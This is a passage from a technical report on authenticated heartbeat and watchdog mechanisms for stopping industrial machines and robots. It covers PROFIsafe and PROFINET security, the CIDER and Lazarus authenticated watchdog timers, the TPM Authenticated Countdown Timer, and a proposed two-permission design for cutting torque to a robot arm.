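The calculation behind that target assumes random errors, but an attacker chooses which bits to change. In 2009, Åkerberg and Björkman showed that someone with access to the network could alter PROFIsafe's safety data without any of the protocol's defences detecting it. Åkerberg's *On Security in Safety Critical Process Control* describes the consequence as control over safety-critical devices on the network. A drive could keep receiving correctly numbered messages on time that report an empty work area while a worker stands in it, so its watchdog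 would never time out.

The underlying weakness is that no cryptographic key protects the safety messages. Åkerberg points out that once an attacker gets past a plant's firewalls, nothing else protects the messages from sabotage.

Åkerberg's remedy combines PROFINET and PROFIsafe with "security modules", which authenticate the data and protect its integrity. A figure in *Efficient integration of secure and safety critical industrial wireless sensor networks* shows such modules protecting the process data that PROFINET carries. PROFIsafe still handles accidental faults.

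FSoE appears to have the same kind of weakness. As the EtherCAT Technology Group describes it, the message contains a command, safety data, checksums and a connection number, but no keyed tag. An ordinary industrial controller can relay these messages between safety devices. This is harmless if the controller is only unreliable, but an intruder who controls it could change the messages. Without authentication in the protocol, protection depends on keeping intruders off the network and out of that controller.

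### What PROFINET's security extensions add

PROFINET now officially addresses this problem with three security classes. Niemann, Waldeck and Eßlinger (2025), in *PROFINET*, describe class 1 as protection against known attacks without cryptography on the messages. For example, it prevents other devices from changing a running machine's network address, and it lets manufacturers sign the files that describe their products. Class 2 authenticates every message, and class 3 also encrypts the control data. Niemann and colleagues consider class 2 sufficient for most plants, since few need to keep their control data secret.

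In class 2, the controller and the device first prove their identities with certificates, which are signed statements that link a public key to a device. The manufacturer installs one certificate, along with a private key that a TPM or similar chip can protect. The plant operator adds other certificates, and the device uses one of these to identify itself to the controller, so the operator decides which devices may communicate. The controller and the device then agree on a shared secret key, which both must protect, and use it to attach a message authentication code (MAC) to each message.

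Office networks commonly use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. Walz, Niemann and colleagues explain in *PROFINET Security* that PROFINET cannot simply adopt TLS for control data, because a connection has several channels that need separate protection and TLS was not built for the tight timing required. PROFINET uses TLS only to set up the connection. The controller has to send its first request unprotected because no key exists yet, so it repeats the request once the key is in place. The device can then check that nobody altered the original, including its choice of encryption method.

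Keys also wear out. Each protected message needs a different number, and the counter must not start again while the same key is in use, or an attacker could replay old messages. A PROFINET connection may have to last for years without a pause, so the two ends replace the key while the machine is running:

1. The controller announces that a new key is due.
2. The device computes and installs the new key, then confirms that it is ready.
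3. The controller starts using the new key for the messages it sends.
4. The device does the same in the other direction.

All of this fits into a field that every protected message already has, so renewing the key adds no traffic. The old key remains valid until both ends are ready to use the new one, so neither has to compute it by a strict deadline. With a less careful method, each key change could have caused an unwanted stop.

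PROFIsafe messages travel inside PROFINET's control data, so class 2 protects them on the network, but only between the two PROFINET endpoints. If an intruder controls software inside an endpoint and changes a safety message before the device adds the MAC, the receiver gets a false message with a valid MAC. Preventing this requires keeping the key inside the certified safety hardware, or at least separating that hardware from the rest of the endpoint.

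PROFINET's security lets operators mix secure and older devices, and a device refuses unprotected connections only if the operator selects that mode. It also leaves protection of the link between a controller and its programming tool to each manufacturer, even though an altered controller program disabled the obstacle stop on Zhu and colleagues' transport robot.

CIP Safety, from the industry body ODVA, is a third major safety protocol. It commonly runs over the network EtherNet/IP. Walz and colleagues note that EtherNet/IP can operate on top of TLS, so protection against forgery again comes from the layer beneath the safety protocol. ODVA presented advances in security at its October 2026 conference, according to Automation World's *ODVA Presents Advances In Security, Industrial Automation At Industry Conference* (2026).

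### What authentication costs in time

Engineers have long worried that cryptography would be too slow for motor control. In *Protecting PROFINET Cyclic Real-Time Traffic*, Müller and Doran timed a MAC based on the hash function SHA-3. On a 3.4 GHz desktop processor, computing one MAC took 19 microseconds (millionths of a second) for 8 bytes of data and 28 for 256 bytes. Ordinary processing of the same messages took less than 1 microsecond.

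The scheme in Müller and Doran's *PROFINET Real-Time Protection Layer* also adds 17 bytes to each message. Fourteen hold the code, two extend the message counter, and one identifies the key. PROFINET's own counter repeats after about two seconds, but the two extra bytes lengthen that to 37 hours, so changing the key daily is enough. Müller and Doran estimate that forging one code would take about 2¹¹² attempts.

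The delay is significant for the fastest motion control. Müller and Doran considered a controller that exchanges 256 bytes with each device every 250 microseconds and may spend half of that time sending control messages. It can serve five devices without protection, but the extra bytes reduce this to four. The controller must then compute eight codes per cycle, four for sending and four for checking, which takes about 227 microseconds. That leaves only 22 microseconds for everything except the control messages.

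A safety heartbeat is much less demanding. With 8 bytes of data, making and checking one authentication code takes about 39 microseconds. A machine moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.04 mm in that time. Even if the small processor in a drive were a hundred times slower, the machine would move only about 4 mm farther. Shortening the watchdog timeout from 40 to 30 milliseconds would reduce the travel by more than that. Computing time is therefore a poor reason to leave a heartbeat unauthenticated, though keys still have to be distributed, stored and renewed.

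These measurements come from a prototype, and PROFINET has since chosen other algorithms, such as AES-GCM. Its actual delays may differ.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Walz and colleagues found no publicly available implementation of the PROFINET extensions. The specification for classes 2 and 3 appeared in summer 2025. Weber (2025) reports in *Successful PROFINET Security Plugfest Demonstrates Progress in Secure Communication* that, in the autumn, nine companies tested whether their implementations worked together.

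By January 2026, class 1 devices were in use, and manufacturers were still testing the functions of classes 2 and 3. IEB Media's *Profibus Security, PROFINET Security Design Guideline and PROFINET V2.5* (2026) adds that version 2.5 of the specification settled the last open issues, including how to distribute certificates. Niemann, who wrote the accompanying planning guideline, described the guideline as an introduction for plants "before products become available on the market".

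Nine companies met for another test in March 2026. Weber (2026) reports in *PROFINET Plugfest 2026* that devices from several manufacturers connected reliably through the new protocol that PROFINET's security now depends on. The first official test cases for that protocol were available by June, according to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Certification* (2026). Manufacturers can't yet use the association's trial security tests to certify a product, and in *Cybersecurity in Industrial Communication Systems* the association promises results from a wider field test by the end of 2026.

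Suppliers are preparing for such products. *Hilscher Unveils Secure Gigabit Network Controllers* (Hale, December 2, 2026) describes two new chips that device makers can build secure industrial equipment on. Before such a chip can protect a motor, someone has to build it into a drive and certify the drive.

Until then, plants rely mainly on separating their networks. elektroniknet's *Cyber-secure Industrial Ethernet* says existing PROFINET installations can already do this and add authenticated communication later. Even with better protocols, security will still depend heavily on how plants set them up. ODVA, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International and two other industry bodies made this point jointly in the OPC Foundation's *Why Secure Industrial Communication Depends on Deployment as well as Protocols* (April 2026).

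European law adds pressure to secure these networks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and all of its requirements apply from December 11, 2027. The EU's Machinery Regulation also requires protection against the corruption of software and data. But according to elektroniknet, the Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers choose protections based on their own risk assessment. A manufacturer that considers a separate network sufficient could continue to sell drives whose heartbeats have no key.

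## A watchdog that only a remote key holder can postpone

Heartbeats in factory networks can stop a motor, but almost none of them use a key. CIDER, which Xu and colleagues presented in 2019, has a heartbeat that malware on the device cannot forge, because a remote server has to sign it. But when the heartbeat lapses, CIDER restarts a computer, and the design would need several changes to stop a motor.

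CIDER is designed to recover large numbers of identical devices after an attack. In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the IoT*, Xu, Huber and colleagues give the example of a company that manages smart traffic lights across California. If an intruder takes over the lights through a weak password, the company has to send workers to reset each one by hand. With CIDER, the company's server can instead choose any software and force a device to run it within a bounded time, an ability the researchers call "dominance".

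The server is the issuer, and two parts of the device enforce its decisions. After every reset, a start-up program checks whether the issuer approves of the main software and replaces the software if not. The authenticated watchdog timer forces a reset when tickets stop arriving. Between resets, the main software, which an intruder may have taken over, controls everything except the timer and a few latches. The latches are hardware locks that software can close but only a reset can open. The start-up program closes them to protect its own code and the device's secret key.

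### Three calls and one ticket

The timer has three functions. The start-up program calls the first, AWDT_Init(*T*, *K*), before it hands over control. This starts a countdown of *T* seconds, for example one day, and stores the issuer's public key *K*. Nobody can cancel or repeat the call before the next reset. If the main software could repeat it, an intruder could set a countdown of ten years, or substitute a different public key and sign tickets with the matching private key. A reset clears the setting, but the start-up program then runs first and makes the call again.

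AWDT_GetNonce returns a fresh random number *n*, and AWDT_PutTicket delivers a ticket to the timer. A ticket has three parts:

ticket = (*n*, *s*, *σ*), where *σ* = Sign(*k*, (*n*, *s*)).

Here *s* is the postponement in seconds and *k* is the issuer's private key. The timer checks that *σ* is a valid signature on *n* and *s* under *K*, and that *n* is the nonce it drew. If both checks succeed, it adds *s* to the time left. Otherwise the countdown continues.

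One renewal goes as follows:

1. The main software gets a nonce from the timer.
2. It sends the nonce to the issuer in a signed attestation that includes the hash of the main software.
3. The issuer looks up the device and the hash, then signs a ticket or declines.
4. The main software passes the ticket to the timer.

The signature check detects any change to the number of seconds, and the nonce check rejects old tickets and tickets meant for another device. The ticket doesn't name the device, so this protection depends on every timer generating unpredictable nonces. The timer must also discard a nonce after use, or the same ticket would work twice.

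An issuer that rejects the hash can still sign a short ticket, so the device keeps running until a convenient time for an update. The main software can check how much time is left and use that time to save its work or put its surroundings into a safe state.

Compromised software can keep running for longer than the life of one ticket. Suppose *T* and every ticket last one day, and an intruder takes over just after a renewal, when the countdown has a day left. If the intruder has also just obtained a new ticket, that adds a second day. After the reset, the same software may start once more without contacting the issuer if it has saved a boot ticket, a signed permission that CIDER uses to speed up starting. The new countdown then gives it a third day. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this extra run and suggest shortening the countdown to compensate.

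Because the timer adds each ticket's seconds to the time left, software that collected many tickets before anyone noticed the intrusion could keep running even longer. Aguirre's chips had the same problem with saved keys. A timer can prevent this by setting the countdown to the ticket's value instead of adding to it.

The issuer also has to detect the intrusion, and the hash doesn't reveal one that began after start-up. Xu and colleagues leave detection to other tools, so the issuer keeps sending tickets until someone has a reason to stop them.

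### What the timer cost on three boards

No microcontroller had an authenticated watchdog timer, so Xu and colleagues built one from a separate chip that costs less than $3 in volume. They estimate that two simpler chips could do the job for less than $1. The timer's logic takes about 200 lines of code, and checking signatures takes another 3,600 lines from a formally verified library. Two data wires connect the timer to the main board, and a third wire runs to the board's reset pin. The chip subtracts one from a counter every second. When the counter reaches zero, the chip signals the reset pin and then resets itself.

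CIDER as a whole is much larger, with about 23,000 lines of code on the device. Most of this is ordinary code for starting the board, reading storage and using the network, and it probably contains bugs. To limit what an intruder can do with those bugs, the start-up program checks the signature on any ticket or update before using it, and runs the networking code as if it were hostile, with the latches closed and the timer running.

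They tried the system on three boards:

| | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $240 | $35, plus $120 for a carrier board | $15 |
| Start-up without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Start-up with a boot ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
| Start-up without a boot ticket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.5 s |
| Start-up with a small update | 15.6 s | 20.8 s | 30.2 s |
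| Slowdown with one-minute tickets | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.64% |

The cheapest board starts slowly, even with a boot ticket, because its small processor takes several seconds to do the cryptography. After startup, all three boards ran ordinary software with negligible overhead, whether they fetched a ticket every 15 seconds or every four hours.

Fetching a ticket from the cloud took 635 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 566 milliseconds. This delay hardly matters for tickets that last hours. If each ticket sets the countdown to *L* and the device renews it every *R*, the device can keep running through an outage of at least *L* − *R*. With one-day tickets and renewal every four hours, the issuer could be offline for 20 hours without causing a reset, but it may also need a day or more to force one.

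### Moving the timer into a cheap microcontroller

On the cheapest devices, an external timer chip would be about as complex as the computer it guards. Huber and colleagues therefore moved the timer into software in Lazarus, their 2020 successor to CIDER. The timer runs in TrustZone-M, the trusted execution environment (TEE) in newer low-end Arm microcontrollers, which cost from a few cents to a few dollars.

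The trusted code controls the chip's ordinary watchdog, which typically can't count beyond a few minutes. To make a one-minute watchdog last ten minutes, the code sets a counter to 10. Shortly before each minute ends, the watchdog interrupts the processor. The trusted code then subtracts one from the counter and, unless the result is negative, restarts the watchdog. Only a valid ticket sets the counter back to 10.

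A watchdog that shares a chip with untrusted software faces risks that a separate chip avoids. The watchdog needs a running clock, but the chip's power-down modes stop that clock, and software can also switch it off in deep sleep. An intruder could use either kind of mode to keep the timer from expiring. Lazarus therefore blocks both and allows only modes that leave the clock running.

Flash memory also needs protection, because malware could wear it out with too many writes and leave nowhere to install a repair. In Lazarus, the main software must send its write requests to the trusted code, which limits where and how often it can write. If a request breaks these limits, the device resets. Developers have to adapt these guards to each product. A robot would also need guards on any setting that could make a motor drive ignore the timer.

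Lazarus has just under 5,000 lines of its own trusted code, plus a cryptographic library of about 3,600 lines and support code from the chip's makers. The system occupies about 93 kB of flash memory, or 14 percent of the test chip's total, and reserves 8 kB of working memory. A 144-byte ticket message contains a message type, a nonce, a hash and a signature, followed by four bytes for the postponement in milliseconds, which can be at most about 50 days.

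Each renewal used 455 milliseconds of processor time, 310 of them on the trusted side. Huber and colleagues measured a total overhead of 0.80 percent with one ticket a minute and 0.01 percent with one an hour. The device also waited 737 milliseconds for the network, but it could do other work while it waited.

In Lazarus, the device's identity depends on the hash of its start-up code, so after an update to that code, the issuer would not recognize the device and might refuse it tickets. Lazarus therefore adds a shared secret that survives the update, so the device can prove that it is the same device and has installed the new code.

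### When tickets don't get through

CIDER and Lazarus both assume that an attacker can block tickets only for a limited time, because network operators will notice and intervene. But an attacker who disabled the device's network hardware could keep tickets from arriving even after the network had recovered. The Wi-Fi chip in Huber and colleagues' prototype, for example, runs its own software, and other researchers have compromised that model of chip.

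For devices that can do useful work offline, Xu and colleagues suggest a safe mode, in which a simple version of the software runs from protected storage and keeps the network switched off. An elevator, for example, could still carry passengers but would stop sending diagnostic data. The device would restart from time to time to try contacting the issuer again.

Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024), in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, dispute the designers' claim that these systems recover unconditionally. They tested Lazarus, whose code is public, by altering messages between the device and the issuer. Any alteration invalidates a signature, so the issuer rejected the requests and the device restarted. The device then waited for a certificate exchange that could not succeed, until its one-hour countdown ran out and it restarted again. Atiiq's doctoral thesis, *Principles and solutions for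 improved availability and code vulnerability detection* (2025), reprints the paper and gives the figures. The device worked for 59.83 seconds of the first hour, or 1.66 percent. Because it never resumed normal work, the share would fall to 0.07 percent over a day-long attack.

Atiiq and Gehrmann added a separate checking program that runs after a lapse and tries to fetch a ticket by itself. If it succeeds, the network is working and the main software is probably at fault, so the issuer can order an update. If it fails, the device treats this as a network attack and enters a minimal mode that needs no tickets. In the same test, this version was available for 3,598.31 seconds of the hour, or 99.95 percent. Switching modes took the other 1.69 seconds.

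That figure counts minimal mode as uptime. In that mode, the prototype read a sensor and saved the measurements locally. Full service ended after about a minute in both versions, so its availability hardly changed. Much of the gain came from building the kind of safe mode that Xu and colleagues had already proposed. The gain still matters for a sensor, which would otherwise have recorded nothing.

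The second test in Atiiq's thesis concerned a fault on the device itself, a known bug in the operating system that Lazarus used. The bug could keep the network from starting, so the device restarted repeatedly, and the issuer couldn't tell this from a network attack. This test is weaker evidence than the first because the bug was not in Lazarus and the researchers had to modify Lazarus's networking code to trigger it. An intruder might still find a similar bug in an unmodified device.

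The new design adds 23,209 lines of code. Its checking program needs protected memory, but the prototype ran it in unprotected memory because the protected area was too small. Atiiq and Gehrmann say the issuer gets "best effort dominance". They knew of no real-world use of CIDER, Lazarus or their own version.

A robot would need a stricter minimal mode than a sensor. Anyone who can block tickets can force the device into this mode, and the issuer can't then stop the device by withholding tickets. If the robot could move freely in minimal mode, an attacker could bypass the heartbeat by blocking it. Minimal mode should therefore keep the motors off, or allow only movements that a trusted local component can limit. By Atiiq and Gehrmann's measure, a robot standing still with its sensors on could count as 99.95 percent available.

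### More than one issuer on a machine

CIDER gives one issuer control of a whole device, but a robot may run software from several companies. *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices* (Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a device divided into virtual machines, which are software computers that share the same hardware. Each company's own issuer signs tickets for that company's virtual machine. If those tickets stop, only that virtual machine restarts.

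They define "strong dominance" in terms of a scheduler, the program that decides which task runs next. An issuer strongly dominates a scheduler if it can choose any code and force the scheduler to run it within a bounded time. If it also needs another issuer to cooperate, it has only weak dominance. On a robot, the manufacturer might strongly dominate the hardware, while a warehouse operator might weakly dominate the program that picks up parcels. The operator could restart only that program, but the manufacturer could shut down everything. "Strong" refers to this authority, not to how hard the system is to attack.

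In this design, software outside the virtual machine collects information about what the machine is doing, and ticket requests include that information. This partly fills the gap in CIDER, where the issuer learns only what the device started. But the trusted code is about 600,000 lines long, not counting the software that manages the virtual machines. If an intruder compromises that code, remote recovery is no longer possible, so a robot's gate should stay outside such a large system.

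### Stolen and lost issuer keys

Xu and colleagues assume that the issuer is secure and do not cover how to protect it. Atiiq and Gehrmann leave securing or distributing the issuer to future work. Huber and colleagues argue that a commercial cloud can apply the full range of industrial security. Yet every device in a fleet may trust the same key, so stealing that key could affect all of them.

A thief with a stolen key and access to the ticket traffic could keep infected devices running after their owner had cut them off. In CIDER the thief could also install new software across the fleet and lock out the owner, because the issuer's key also authorises software updates, and an update can replace the public key on the device. Separate keys for tickets and updates limit this damage, and Lazarus installs one trusted key for the issuer and another for software. The timer should also enforce its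 own maximum ticket duration, so that one forged ticket can't keep a device running for weeks.

If the owner lost the only copy of the key, every device would reset when its last ticket ran out. Once a device had used any saved boot ticket, it would be stuck in recovery or safe mode. The owner couldn't send a new public key, because the devices would accept it only if it were signed with the lost key. Someone would have to visit each device, which CIDER was designed to avoid.

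An issuer can keep its private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder on the server can't copy the key but may still be able to request signatures, so the module should limit how many tickets it signs and for how long. It needs an equally well protected backup.

The device must store the issuer's public key so that no one can replace it. It must also keep its attestation key secret, because an intruder who stole that key could pass off an infected device as clean and obtain tickets for it. On the Raspberry Pi board, Xu and colleagues stored the key's secret in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that cost $2.09. The other two boards had suitable protection built in.

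To avoid depending on one key, an owner can use *m*-of-*n* signing, in which a ticket is valid only if at least *m* of *n* separate issuers sign it. The table assumes that each issuer is unreachable 1 percent of the time, that each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Time without valid tickets | Yearly chance that thieves can sign tickets |
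|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three signatures improves both figures by a factor of more than 30, while each of the other options improves one figure and worsens the other. The benefit disappears if the events aren't independent, for instance if all three issuers run the same software in the same cloud, or decide what to sign based on a single database.

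Two signatures take about twice as long to check as one. With a threshold signature, each issuer holds a share of one private key, and any *m* of them can jointly compute a single ordinary signature. The timer then needs only one public key and one check, but the issuers have to exchange messages before they can sign.

Issuers also need to replace keys occasionally. In CIDER, the main software stores an update containing the new public key. After the next reset, the start-up program checks the update's signature and installs the update. Devices won't all restart at once, so the issuer has to keep signing with the old key until every device has switched. For a robot, the change could wait for scheduled maintenance.

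After a theft, this procedure becomes a race between the owner and the thief, who can also sign an update. A separate recovery key, kept offline and used only to approve new issuer keys, would let the owner replace the stolen key first. The recovery key suits *m*-of-*n* signing because it is rarely needed and a delay of a few hours does little harm.

### An intruder with a screwdriver

Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that need physical access or even proximity, because they focus on attacks that scale to thousands of devices. This exclusion is reasonable for air-quality sensors, but robots work among people. An owner tired of unwanted stops may have both the tools and a motive to disable the timer.

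The most exposed part of CIDER's external timer is its connection to the board. If that connection fails or someone tampers with it, the countdown may reach zero without resetting the board. In a robot, designers can fix this by making a lost signal stop the motor and by putting the timer, the signature check and the torque switch in one sealed unit. The tamper sensors that Tegmark and Omohundro propose could also protect this unit.

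CIDER limits what an intruder can gain from opening one device. The timer contains no private key, and each device has a different secret, so taking one robot apart wouldn't let anyone sign tickets for the rest.

### Stopping a motor instead of restarting a computer

In CIDER, a reset returns the computer to a clean state, and it can start work again within seconds. But a reset doesn't necessarily stop a motor, because a motor drive often has its own processor and may continue with its last command while the main computer restarts. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem on the Raspberry Pi board, where resetting the processor didn't reset the storage chip, so they soldered a wire between the two. A robot's timer likewise needs a direct connection to each drive's safe torque off input.

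CIDER's timer sends a signal when the countdown ends, so if the timer chip has failed, the reset may never come. A motor timer should instead permit torque only while it sends a continuous signal, so that a dead chip or a broken wire stops the motor. A chip that fails with the signal stuck on would still be dangerous, which is a reason to use two processors that check each other, as factory safety devices typically do.

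In CIDER, a device can run for *T* seconds after start-up before it needs its first ticket. A robot with the same rule could move without permission for *T* seconds after every start or restart, so AWDT_Init should instead set the robot's countdown to zero, with torque off.

After a lapse, a motor timer should keep the motor off even when tickets return, until an operator confirms that the area is clear, as PROFIsafe normally requires. CIDER's timer instead resets itself after resetting the board, so that both can start afresh. Because a motor timer tracks how long remains before a lapse, it can also warn the drive early enough for a controlled stop before the torque goes off.

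The largest change is in timing. A CIDER ticket would have to last about 2.3 seconds to cover the average fetching time plus three standard deviations. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 2.3 metres in that time, before any braking. The counter's one-second steps could add almost another metre. Lazarus avoids the external chip, but its trusted code takes 310 milliseconds to handle one ticket, while the robot arm's tickets last only 100 milliseconds. Huber and colleagues note that the main chip's cryptographic hardware can create and check a signature in 116 milliseconds, which is still too slow for the arm.

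A robot could use two heartbeats and keep torque on only while both were valid. The remote issuer would sign a ticket every few minutes to confirm that it still approved of the robot and its software. A trusted module on the robot would check the work area and send the gate a new permission every few milliseconds, protected by a message authentication code (MAC). Müller and Doran's measurements suggest that MACs are fast enough for this. Using a MAC would require the gate to hold a secret key, but that key could be unique to the robot.

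With this arrangement, the remote issuer could stop a stolen robot, or a whole fleet with a newly discovered fault, within minutes. The local module would stop the arm when a worker stepped into the zone, even if the internet connection was slow. A long network outage would still stop the robot once its last remote ticket expired, so the owner would have to weigh how long the robot should work offline against how quickly the issuer should be able to stop it.

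## The TPM's own countdown timer, and how it could be wired to a motor

Xu and colleagues had to add a separate chip to their boards because no microcontroller had an authenticated watchdog timer. In November 2019, the standard for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) gained one, called the Authenticated Countdown Timer. A TPM with this timer can restart a computer unless a key holder keeps postponing the deadline.

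The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, announced the timer in June 2020 as a way to regain control of a compromised machine. As in CIDER, a cloud service signs tickets for devices that pass its health check, and a device that stops receiving tickets restarts into recovery firmware.

The same timer could help stop a robot's motor. But it counts in whole seconds, so the robot also needs a faster watchdog. Some faults also stop the timer from sending a signal, so the drive must not let the motor run when no signal arrives.

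### One command and one counter

The timer is a 32-bit counter that falls by one every second while the TPM has power. The command TPM2_ACT_SetTimeout sets it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025), from version 184 of the standard, says the command takes a whole number of seconds, which replaces the time left instead of adding to it as in CIDER. Ten five-minute tickets delivered together therefore leave only five minutes. Version 185 followed in March 2026, according to the group's *TPM 2.0 Library*.

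When the counter reaches zero, the TPM sets an attribute called "signaled". The effect outside the chip is "platform dependent", so the machine's manufacturer chooses it. For PCs, the Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) lets the TPM change the voltage on an output pin, which the manufacturer can connect to a signal that resets the computer. In a robot, the pin could be wired to the drive's safe torque off circuit.

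Setting a running timer to zero also triggers the signal, so an issuer can order a stop by signing a ticket for zero seconds. If that ticket doesn't arrive, the timer still triggers the signal when it runs out.

A late ticket is more of a problem because, after a lapse, any ticket for one second or more clears the signal and starts a new countdown. A computer has already restarted by then, but a motor connected directly to the pin would regain torque. The drive therefore needs a latch that only an operator can reset.

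The timer is also slow. A new setting can take up to a second to take effect, because the TPM waits for the next tick of its clock. A one-second countdown therefore ends between one and two seconds after the TPM receives the command. A robot hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel 1 to 2 metres in that time, then about 0.1 metres more while braking at 5 m/s². With the same brakes, a 30-millisecond factory watchdog stops the hand within 0.14 metres. One-second tickets from the cloud would also cause constant unwanted stops, because many would arrive too late.

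### Who can postpone the stop

A caller can authorise the command by giving the password of the machine's start-up firmware or by satisfying a policy attached to the timer. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the firmware has "ultimate control", because it can also use its password to replace the policy. Every full reset of the TPM clears the policy, and the firmware has to install a new one.

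The firmware can install a policy that only a party trusted by the manufacturer can satisfy. It then starts the countdown immediately, so malware can't prevent a restart by blocking that party. Or the firmware can let the machine's owner choose the policy and leave the timer off, because the owner may not want it. In a robot, this choice determines whether the manufacturer or the owner can stop the machine. If the manufacturer holds the only key and closes its server, every robot that depends on the server stops.

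The recommended policy accepts a signed "deferral ticket", which works much like a ticket in CIDER. Leaving out an optional label, the ticket is

Sign(*k*, *H*(*n*, *e*, *c*)),

where *k* is the issuer's private key, *H* a hash function, *n* the TPM's current nonce, *e* an expiry setting and *c* a hash of the command, including the number of seconds. The nonce changes after each successful command, so a ticket works only once. The expiry setting must be positive, because a negative value can make the TPM hand out a reusable authorisation that would postpone the stop again and again.

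The hash *c* limits how long a ticket can last. Without a limit, one ticket could postpone the stop by about 136 years, the most that a 32-bit counter of seconds can hold. The policy can fix the number of seconds, or the issuer can choose it for each ticket. A fixed number is safer if someone steals the issuer's key, because the thief has to keep issuing new tickets and loses control once the owner replaces the key. But it rules out the zero-second ticket used to order a stop.

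Policies can get around this by combining conditions with AND and OR. A robot's policy could accept the issuer's signature only on a ticket for 300 seconds or zero seconds. The same operators can require two of three issuers *A*, *B* and *C* to sign: (*A* and *B*) or (*A* and *C*) or (*B* and *C*).

If the issuer uses a message authentication code (MAC) instead of a signature, the TPM also holds the secret key. The Trusted Computing Group advises restricting such a key so that the TPM can use it only to check tickets, not to issue them.

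### Sleep, faults and resets

When a computer goes to sleep, the TPM can save the countdown and resume it later. An intruder could exploit this by repeatedly waking the machine with an old saved value. To limit this, the TPM saves only half the time left if nobody has set the timer since the last wake-up. With a ten-minute ticket, the intruder could gain at most 600 + 600 + 300 + 150 + … seconds, or just under 30 minutes. A robot can avoid this by keeping torque off after waking until a new ticket arrives.

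A TPM that detects an internal fault enters a failure mode, in which it should continue the countdown but reject requests to postpone it. The robot then usually stops, but if the fault is in the timer itself, the stop signal may never come. The standard does not define what the timer does during a TPM firmware update, so the robot's torque should be off before one begins.

The timer's most serious weakness for controlling a motor is that a full reset of the TPM sets the countdown to zero without triggering the signal. This does no harm in a computer, because the TPM normally resets together with the rest of the machine, and the timer is meant to force a restart anyway. In a robot, a reset of the TPM alone would remove the deadline while the motor kept turning.

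A dead chip or a broken wire would also leave the motor running, because the pin, like CIDER's timer, signals only when time runs out. Inverting the signal, so that a voltage permits torque, would not be enough, because the pin would give the same output after a TPM reset as it does while time remains.

### Microsoft's challenge and token

In the Microsoft patent *Cryptographic hardware watchdog*, Thom, Telfer and colleagues (2022) describe a similar timer that always restarts the device when it runs out. The TPM sets a challenge whose answer it can check but not produce, and the device asks a remote service for the token that solves it. If the token arrives in time, the TPM resets the countdown and later sets a new challenge. Otherwise the device restarts from read-only memory, which malware cannot alter. Microsoft applied for the patent in March 2019, about seven months before the timer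 entered the standard, and three of the five inventors are among the standard's listed contributors.

The patent suggests intervals of ten minutes, two hours, a day or a week. These suit its main example, an electricity meter that records usage erratically because of malware, but they are far too long to protect a worker near a robot arm.

In one version, the challenge is a target hash and the token is a text that produces it, much as in one of Aguirre's designs for AI chips. The service may already know the text or may compute it. Computing it is less secure, because an intruder with enough computing power could do the same. The patent also describes a signed "health ticket" containing a nonce, which avoids this problem and is closer to what the standard adopted.

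Thom and colleagues are more specific than the standard about when to withhold a token. Their reasons include signs of malware, a missing software update, a failure to restart on request and a failure to answer status requests. The service can give a device several chances before forcing a restart. The issuer of a robot's tokens would need to be similarly lenient, or a late software update could stop a production line mid-shift.

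A restart can also be the wrong response for a machine that moves. The patent lists a crane among the machines that could contain such a device. If a crane is holding a load when its computer restarts, the brakes have to hold the load without the computer.

A firmware update could add the patented function to existing TPMs that have a protected watchdog timer, but the others would need new hardware.

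### Finding a chip with the timer

The timer is optional in PC TPMs. A manufacturer that includes it must provide one timer, but the draft PC profile makes the output pin optional too. The Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends that TPM vendors explain how to configure the pin, to avoid "unintended results". For example, the TPM may read the pin's voltage at start-up and treat that level as normal, so the surrounding circuit has to hold the pin at the right level before the chip starts.

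A datasheet may not show whether a chip has the timer. Revision 1.59 of the standard introduced the timer, but a chip can comply with that revision without having it. Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB 9673 TPM2.0* (2023) lists compliance with revision 1.59, and STMicroelectronics' *ST33KTPM-IDevID* lists the same for the chip that product is based on. STMicroelectronics' *ST33KTPM2XSPI* describes configurable input and output pins, but these don't show that the chip has the timer either, because they can serve other purposes.

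Software support is easier to find. For example, wolfSSL's *TPMS_ACT_DATA* documents the timer's data structure in a library for programs that use TPMs. But a library can only send the command, and the chip may reject it. A robot builder should ask the manufacturer for written confirmation and test the timer and the pin on a sample.

Fitting a TPM to a robot's computer is already practical. Developers on an NVIDIA forum discuss connecting Infineon TPMs to the company's Jetson boards, small computers popular in robotics, and setting up TPMs in firmware. A TPM gives the computer protected keys and attestation, but the motors need a separate connection.

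### A motor that needs two permissions

The following hypothetical design uses two heartbeats for a robot arm with a TPM. The remote issuer grants a slow permission that lasts five minutes, and the trusted module grants a fast one that lasts 30 milliseconds.

1. The robot starts with torque off. Its start-up firmware installs a policy that accepts the issuer's tickets for 300 seconds or for zero.
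2. Once a minute, the main computer fetches a ticket and passes it to the TPM.
3. Once a second, the trusted module asks the TPM how much time is left.
4. Every 10 milliseconds, the trusted module checks the speed and the zone. If both are acceptable and the TPM's last answer showed time left, it sends the gate in the drive a numbered permission with a MAC.
5. The gate restarts a 30-millisecond countdown whenever it receives a valid permission. If the countdown ends, it triggers safe torque off.

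The TPM's output pin provides a separate way to stop the arm. When the timer expires, the pin opens a relay in the safe torque off circuit, and the relay stays open until an operator resets it. The trusted module's readings cover cases in which the pin does not signal. After a reset, for example, the TPM reports that no time is left.

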